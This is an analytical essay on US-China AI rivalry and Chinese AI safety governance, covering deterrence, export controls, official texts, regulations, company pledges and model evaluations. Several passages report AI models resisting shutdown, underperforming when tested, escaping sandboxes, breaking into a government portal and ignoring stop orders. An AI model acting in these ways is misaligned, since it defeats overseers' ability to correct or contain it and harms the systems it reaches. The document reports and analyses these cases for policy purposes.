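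A state that fears another's AI project could start by spying on it, then secretly tamper with the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally fire missiles at them. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and a rival could sabotage the work. Each side should therefore expect to lose any project that frightens the other enough, which should deter both from seeking dominance.

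Hendrycks and colleagues share McGuire's support for chip controls and his doubts about voluntary pauses. But they say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, which is what McGuire wants China to have. Their scheme also requires a good deal of contact, because each side has to know which projects would provoke an attack and how the other would interpret each step of escalation. They even hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow inspections.

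The hardest part of the scheme may be deciding when an ordinary project has become a bid for dominance, because AI improves gradually and outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has set out the changes the scheme would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

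### Does seeking a lead make AI less safe?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence make the race a bad idea. They grant these assumptions, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that governments know this.

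If China expected to lose, it would have reason to attack before the American project succeeded. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Under these assumptions, people are also more likely to lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene, and that leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans and could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

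Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about national survival would build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise fear that a race would lead officials to accept double-digit risks of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

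Supporters of chip controls can reasonably answer that controls can widen the gap without making American companies go faster. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. But Chinese officials may not see the difference. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by then. In 2024 Amodei wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma, the spiral of mutual fear that Founders Pledge hopes dialogue can interrupt.

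Anthropic also argues that a wide lead would be safer, because a close race pushes companies to skip safety tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Katzke and Futerman agree about the close race but disagree with Anthropic about whether China would tolerate a wide gap. Anthropic says China has so far responded to being behind by smuggling chips and copying models. Katzke and Futerman would expect this of a rival that can still keep up, and it is weak evidence of how China would act if it were two years behind with no way to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

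### Amodei's attempt to combine the two

Amodei has long supported chip controls. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that this made the controls more important. In September 2026 he also called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to help build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

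The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposed any slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

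The two halves are consistent if the controls keep China far enough behind for democracies to slow down first. But eventually China would have to slow down too, while accepting controls designed to keep it behind. The *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group of countries will struggle to verify compliance or win legitimacy. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. That does not make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent estimates of what the controls achieve.

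### What later evidence can decide

The claim about the size of the lead is the easiest to check. If the US government closes the loopholes and the gap on an index like Epoch's stays near eight months for another two years, McGuire's forecast will have been wrong. If the gap grows to 18 months, the next question is whether American companies use the extra time to delay dangerous models or release them without delay and keep the bigger lead.

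The new dialogue will test McGuire's claim about talks. If Chinese officials report incidents and share testing methods while the chip controls stay in place, they want more from the dialogue than chips. If they suspend the dialogue until the controls loosen, the claim will be much more plausible.

The claim that strength brings agreement is harder to test, because the full test requires China to be far behind, and by then it may be too late to try a different policy. Washington can get some earlier evidence by watching whether Beijing responds to tighter controls with offers or retaliation. The demands that Chinese regulators make of their own companies are evidence of how seriously Beijing takes safety. But no measurement can determine how much extra risk of an AI accident is worth accepting to keep powerful AI out of the hands of an authoritarian government.

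## What Chinese officials and scholars want from engagement

Chinese leaders have set out their aims in a series of texts on AI governance since 2023. They want AI to stay under human control, the United Nations to be at the centre of any international rules, every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and restrictions on the technology to end. The texts usually present these aims together, so quoting only the one about human control gives a misleading picture of what China is offering. McGuire and others who want a large American lead infer Beijing's aims mostly from how its delegates behave in talks.

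### The official texts

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas investment programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the UN then sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

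The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, AI that always remains under human control, and joint work against misuse by terrorists. It also asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which presumably refers to American chip controls.

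Safety is the tenth of 13 points in the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). That point covers risk assessment, data security, research spending, and sharing information about threats, but it does not repeat the 2023 demand for human control. One of the plan's more practical ideas, listed under help for developing countries, is to set up platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments.

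Xi gave the subject more weight on 17 July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before, according to the German broadcaster DW. Safety was one of the four main points of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say what would count as loss of control, who would do the monitoring, or what a government should do after a warning.

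Xi was more specific about development. He promised poorer countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The conference's closing document goes into more detail on safety than Xi's speech. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian, the Chinese hosts ask the world's leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models and protect against systemic risks. They want AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to have clear limits on what they may decide and to keep a record of what they did. They also call for global crisis arrangements against terrorist and criminal misuse. The statement is not binding, but its requests would be easier for a regulator to turn into rules than those in the speech.

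### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up as an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

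Twenty-nine countries, 12 of them Asian and 10 African, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* matches those counts and includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38, according to the Russian report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* from Клерк.ру. In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to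 Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

WAICO's main purpose is to help poorer countries build and use AI. The chair's statement describes its aim as bridging the "AI divide". *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised a focus on capacity building in the Global South when China ratified the agreement. Xinhua lists safety among the aims, but neither its summary of the agreement nor the chair's statement mentions any power to test models or inspect laboratories. China is also probably the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. As described, WAICO would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though it may do a lot to widen access to it.

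Tanner and colleagues think WAICO reflects a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories by summer 2026. Kazakhstan joined both, so at least one government does not think it has to choose between them.

### What the three demands would mean

Giving the UN a central role would affect which subjects come first. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A process run by 193 governments will therefore probably spend much of its time on access to AI. This suits Beijing, but many of the other governments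 want it too.

Beijing is open to forums other than the UN. In late September, Guo called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The case for equal rights is that countries that came late to a technology should not have to accept rules that keep them behind. Xi spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice". Equal limits would be consistent with this principle, but an agreement that froze computing power or model capabilities at today's levels would not, because it would also freeze today's ranking. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

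Beijing often objects to technology restrictions alongside raising concerns about safety. In his speech, Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI right after his sentence on human control. But none of these texts makes cooperation on safety conditional on ending chip controls. This is some evidence against McGuire's claim that Beijing uses safety talks mainly to get the controls loosened, although negotiators can set conditions in private that their leaders leave out of speeches.

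### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Beijing reacted angrily when Amodei proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies slow down while the United States kept its chip controls. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo's official explanation that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody. The *Global Times* saw the essay as an attempt to contain China. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

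Earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and that Washington wanted a monopoly.

These replies discuss who would gain from Amodei's plan but do not address his main reason for it, which is that AI may be advancing faster than people can learn to control it. So they do not show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally and came without chip controls. Nothing in the official texts suggests that Beijing is seeking one. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

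Li Yan heads the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign-policy think tank. In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* (2026), an article for Chinese business readers, Li writes that nobody yet knows which technical route AI will take and that no country can foresee or control its development alone. Li argues that export controls can only delay the technology's spread in some places, and that rules made by rival blocs leave gaps that let dangers such as loss of control cross borders.

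Li concludes that the great powers should open up and show restraint in their competition, but does not say what either should refrain from doing. Amodei could accept most of Li's premises and reach a different conclusion, since nobody being able to foresee a technology is also a reason to go more slowly.

### What the scholars propose

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, has published one of the more detailed Chinese agendas for talks with Washington, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026). It sorts AI risks into three groups taken from the International AI Safety Report.

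The first is misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, where Xiao sees the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two governments could agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable operations. The second is malfunction, for which she wants a joint technical group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, and ways of reporting incidents. The third is systemic risk, meaning harm to society at large, such as lost jobs or damage to children. Xiao expects this to be the least politically sensitive of the three, though it is also the least connected to global catastrophic risk.

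Xiao also wants designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because a government may mistake another country's AI failure for an attack and have little time to learn the real cause. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Delaying sanctions would be a much smaller concession for Washington than lifting its chip controls.

Other scholars made proposals around the Beijing summit in May 2026. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarised several of them and noted that they are not official policy. They go beyond the government mainly by naming mechanisms where officials state principles:

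| Subject | Official position | Scholars' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fails or escapes control | Keep AI under human control; refine measures against loss of control | Xiao: shared test methods, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology and risk frameworks |
| Nuclear weapons | People, not AI, decide on their use, as Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 | Sun Chenghao (Tsinghua): extend this to Britain, France and Russia, and agree red lines for AI in nuclear command systems |
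| Exchange of safety information | Share information on risks and threats | Cai Cuihong (Fudan University): reciprocal exchange on incidents, evaluation and red-teaming, with no framework that Washington defines alone |
| Who should lead | The United Nations | A CICIR essay: only China and the United States can drive the world towards an effective framework |

The CICIR essay departs from the official line on leadership, at least in emphasis. Xiao departs from it more openly, writing that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and has let the United States shape much of the discussion. She also finds contradictions in both governments' policies. None of these proposals would limit how capable a model may become. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further by signing an open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments.

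It is hard to tell how much the scholars influence the government. Xiao and Cai both called for lines of communication about AI incidents in May, and in September the two governments agreed to create one. But *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state television report, says that according to Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, the governments had already agreed on it in principle in May. The scholars may have been explaining a policy that officials had already begun to consider.

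### How to read such statements

Officials who want stricter AI tests have a stronger case if they can quote a speech by Xi. About two weeks after Xi announced the 2023 initiative, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China suggested that the standards committee TC260 use the initiative as a guiding framework for its standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework the following year, though it might have written one anyway.

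The 2026 speech set off similar activity. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The plan's eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, as well as security. The departments must have drafted it before Xi spoke, so the speech was partly an occasion to release work already done. The next day, Xue Lan praised Xi's questions about AI on state television, according to Fudan University. Such praise shows that the subject has the leader's approval, but it is little guide to which part of the speech officials will act on, because a ministry that wants faster growth can quote Xi as easily as one that wants safety tests.

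Much of the Shanghai speech was aimed at foreign listeners. One person at the conference told Fortune (2026) that it presented China as a reliable partner for developing countries. The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the line about forestalling loss of control but keeps the ones about human control and overstretched national security. The ministry cut most of Xi's closing remarks, so it may have dropped the line only for length, but the omission suggests that it did not consider the line essential.

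The concern about loss of control is also raised within China, however. Li wrote about it for a Chinese audience, and Pekingnology noted that Xue discussed the risks of AI in the *People's Daily*. State television also covered AI accidents at length, but Chen illustrates the danger with American cases, including an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal. Such coverage can lead viewers to take the risk seriously but attribute it to American companies.

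A MIRI memo from July 2026 presents encouraging Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate, and they do support that. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button.

But MIRI's memo quotes selectively. It includes Xi's sentence on human control but stops just before his complaint about overstretching national security. It quotes the 2023 initiative's support for an international institution but omits its attack on technological monopolies. Only the scholars in the memo warn of human extinction. The official statements all come from international meetings or texts addressed to other countries, so the memo shows little about what officials tell their own ministries.

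MIRI's memo also records very few actions. A government that wants to prevent loss of control has to make sacrifices, such as paying people to test models or holding back a Chinese model that fails. The closest the memo comes is the founding of CnAISDA, and for that entry it cites a quotation from the association's website and warnings from its leaders, but nothing the association has done.

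## Whether Chinese institutions act on catastrophic AI risk

Chinese officials have said for several years that AI must stay under human control. What they require of companies, what companies do voluntarily, and how Chinese models behave in tests are better evidence of how much they mean it. By November 2026, official guidance to developers covered loss of control and AI-assisted weapons in some detail, but mandatory rules dealt mostly with content, data and reliability. The government had begun drafting a binding standard for AI agents.

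### Rules and plans

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for an "AI safety supervision system". According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers expected this to lead to a Chinese institute that would test frontier models. In February 2025 China launched CnAISDA, which has no testing functions of its own.

Later documents were more specific. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. The table adds the measures that followed.

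| Document | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Political content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights, reliability | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
| Third Plenum decision (July 2024) | A "supervision system" for AI safety, without details | Party and state bodies, as a general direction |
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | "AI security" incidents, listed beside earthquakes and infectious diseases | Officials who plan for emergencies |
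| National standard GB/T 45654 (April 2025) | 31 risks of much the same kinds as in the Interim Measures | Nobody directly, but it spells out how to meet the Interim Measures |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Loss of control; nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Nobody |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | "Operational loss of control" | Developers, as policy guidance |
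| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; AI that improves itself | Nobody |
| Mandatory standard on AI agents (drafting approved in July 2026) | Agents that exceed their permissions, misuse tools or stray from the user's intent | Providers of agents to the public, once it is in force |

The Interim Measures already give regulators a way to block the release of a dangerous model. A company whose model could sway public opinion or mobilise people has to register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. Regulators could add a test of whether the model helps people make a pathogen, but so far they haven't. The assessment covers only services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use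 it internally without an assessment.

TC260, the standards committee, was much more precise about censorship than about extreme risk in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI. A provider must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, while models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves only have to be treated "with caution" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). A company can check whether it has followed the rule on users, but it would be hard to say what counts as failing to treat a model with caution.

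TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework takes extreme risk much more seriously. The committee has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and each has presented loss of control as less hypothetical. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in the first version, the committee could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself and seeking power. The second version added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

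By its third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260's framework included a box on reported cases of unexpected behaviour. It covers models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its progress may escape human prediction and control.

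The same document makes promoting innovation "the first priority" of AI governance, and on catastrophic risk it calls only for active study of shared norms. It also lists other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, adds that the list includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". Its commentator concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears it escaping the order of state and society. TC260 plainly worries about both, so this contrast is too neat, but it does explain why censorship and runaway AI appear in the same text. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 also combined the two, with growing concern about loss of control and misuse of open-source models alongside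 the Party's focus on information content.

Emergency planning is harder to interpret. The 2025 national plan places AI incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. But "AI security" could also mean a data leak. TC260's more detailed emergency guide, issued in September 2025, sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten types, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models. It tells providers how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents. Zhang and colleagues still call measures to prevent catastrophes during research and development "underdeveloped".

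### Agents and open models

Regulators have moved fastest on AI agents, which can do damage without a person carrying out their suggestions. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber emergency team warned that it could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. They cited data security, and the danger was far from catastrophic, but they restricted a popular product partly because of what it might do on its own.

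In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In the guidelines, "operational loss of control" probably means an agent that exceeds its task, which is much less serious than an AI nobody can stop. But the same safeguards would help with both.

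The mandatory standard would go further, because regulators could use it to decide which agents may enter the market and how to test them. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the national standards authority had approved the drafting of the standard, which would set basic safety requirements for public-facing agents. The state-owned telecom operator China Mobile is leading the work with a standards institute and the national cyber emergency team. Xinhua describes the standard as the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety, and as a way for China to gain influence over international rules.

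For biological misuse, the biggest gap is open-weight models, which leading Chinese developers favour and anyone can download and alter. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then fix every copy. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that counts exemptions for open-source AI among the pillars of Chinese regulation. If a future open model could give real help with a pathogen, a rule for online services would do little about copies already on people's computers.

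### What companies promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed safety commitments. Three of the companies were Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026, and five of the 17 other signatories had also failed to do so. If these eight companies had been a random selection from the 20 signatories, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about 5% of the time. The difference is therefore probably not just chance, though it may have more to do with the companies' size or resources than with their nationality.

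The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and their plans for loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research. The scores involve judgment and cover what companies wrote, not what they did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

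A published framework at least lets outsiders notice when a company weakens it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. China has no such law, but Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, also signed domestic commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the problems they find. An updated version, presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025, added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Five companies signed for the first time, but DeepSeek was missing from the signatories, according to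 AI Frontiers. The Chinese pledges resemble the Seoul ones, but none of the Chinese pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote commits companies to withholding a dangerous model.

Despite its absence, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, though it hasn't published the results. Concordia AI, the safety organisation that Brian Tse runs from Beijing and Singapore, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

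Low transparency is common outside China too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents from several countries, including ByteDance's. It found none for 135 of 240 safety entries, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all of the 30 run on American models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But another comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, covering more than 40 policy documents from China and the United States, found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

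Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has come closest to acting on catastrophic AI risk. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia. Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework recommends checking for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two existing tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

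The laboratory also used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. This is real work on catastrophic risk, done inside China at some expense. But the framework is only an example for other developers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba adopt it.

### Tests of Chinese models

Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which 94% of DeepSeek's answers were harmful under standard attacks, compared with 8% of answers from American models. This is evidence of how well DeepSeek trained its model to refuse, but it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon, since a model can comply with a request and still answer it badly.

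The testers worked for a government that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and that could have influenced which models they compared and which results they publicised. This is no reason to think they invented the numbers, and small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can check its side of the comparison.

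The Chinese assessment applies to a service, and a company can add filters to it that a test of the model alone would miss. It therefore goes slightly too far to conclude from the 94% figure that Chinese regulators let through a model with almost no protection. But someone who downloads the weights gets none of those filters, so the figure is more relevant to misuse abroad than to the app that people use in China.

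Chinese institutes have since published their own tests. In November 2025 CAICT, the think tank inside the industry ministry, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often a person without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance found that some models it tested exceeded their permissions or ignored human instructions to stop.

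In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. American models had escaped from theirs the month before, so the two countries' models look alike on this kind of behaviour. Because none of these tests repeats the American comparison of refusals, they can't show whether newer Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

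### What Chinese experts think

Wasil and Durgin collected statements from many eminent Chinese scientists who fear an AI catastrophe. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, warned in 2020 that AI systems ready to harm people to survive would bring disaster for humanity. He wrote this three years before the first IDAIS meeting between senior Chinese and Western scientists, so those meetings cannot have given him the idea.

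The collection doesn't show how common such views are, because Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" and focused on statements that acknowledged extreme danger, mostly from senior people likely to advise the government. Someone who searched for Chinese experts dismissing the danger could probably have collected a few pages of statements too. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge this limitation and attribute concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of scholars.

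The World Internet Conference's more recent *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, gives some idea of what a wider group can agree on. It lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and CAICT, as well as Xue Lan, the government adviser from Tsinghua. It ranks criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers. It concludes that catastrophic risks could have severe consequences but that people do not yet understand what would trigger them.

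The recommendations are stronger than this ranking suggests. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the document recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. It also recommends that work that could lead to superintelligence proceed cautiously until there is adequate evidence that people can control it. The document does not cover military AI and does not represent any institution's official position.

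Yi Zeng, who once signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Given Zeng's concern, one would expect catastrophic risk to rank high. Its more modest place may reflect what the Chinese contributors would accept, or they may have given more weight to harms that had already happened.

China also nominated a member of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), but the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Neither Wasil and Durgin nor the World Internet Conference surveyed Chinese researchers, so their work cannot show what proportion of the field expects a catastrophe. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping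 human control*. He knows the field well, but his organisation promotes AI safety in China, so he probably meets a disproportionate number of people who agree with him.

### Censorship, display or a lower priority

China's 2026 measures on AI agents suggest that Chinese officials mean more than censorship when they talk about AI safety. A regulator who cared only about forbidden opinions would have little reason to restrict OpenClaw or to write a standard for agents that exceed their permissions. Sceptics can argue that officials mean only censorship, and that was close to the truth for the rules in force in 2025. Much of the regulatory system still deals with political content.

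The Chinese public also hears warnings about catastrophic AI risk, which suggests that the concern is not just a display for foreigners. That suspicion has some basis, since CnAISDA mostly engages with foreigners, and TC260 published Framework 3.0 in Chinese and English shortly before a summit with the United States. But in a commentary on the CAC's website, cited by China Daily, a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher presents Framework 2.0 as protecting humanity's long-term survival. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. A mandatory standard would also impose costs on Chinese companies, which a display would not need to do.

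The evidence best fits the view that Chinese institutions are genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risk but rank it below growth. AI Frontiers reached this conclusion in 2025, and TC260 comes close to saying so by calling innovation the first priority. The Standard adds that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable through standards and state oversight. Policymakers who believe this can write rules for runaway agents and still want Chinese companies to catch up as fast as possible. Framework 3.0, which warns about self-improving AI, appeared on 14 September 2026. The same day, a *China Daily* editorial dismissed American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

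Officials can still adopt useful rules on a low-priority risk when the rules place little burden on developers. Restricting OpenClaw in government offices had very little effect on China's leading AI developers. Stopping one of them from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be a harder test of a regulator's willingness to act, and none of the measures so far has led to that. The tests required by the agent standard may show how much burden officials will accept to reduce the risk of loss of control, but the standard's announced scope does not include help with biological weapons.

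## Whether outsiders changed Chinese arms-control policy in the past

In the early 1980s China had not joined most of the agreements that limit nuclear weapons. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, China became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996. Chinese officials dealt with foreign diplomats and scientists throughout these years, so the record of outside contact is much longer for arms control than for AI.

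Two books explain differently why China changed its arms-control policy. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston emphasises the influence of the international bodies China had joined, including China's wish for approval from other members. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros gives more weight to American pressure and rewards.

### Copying, approval and persuasion

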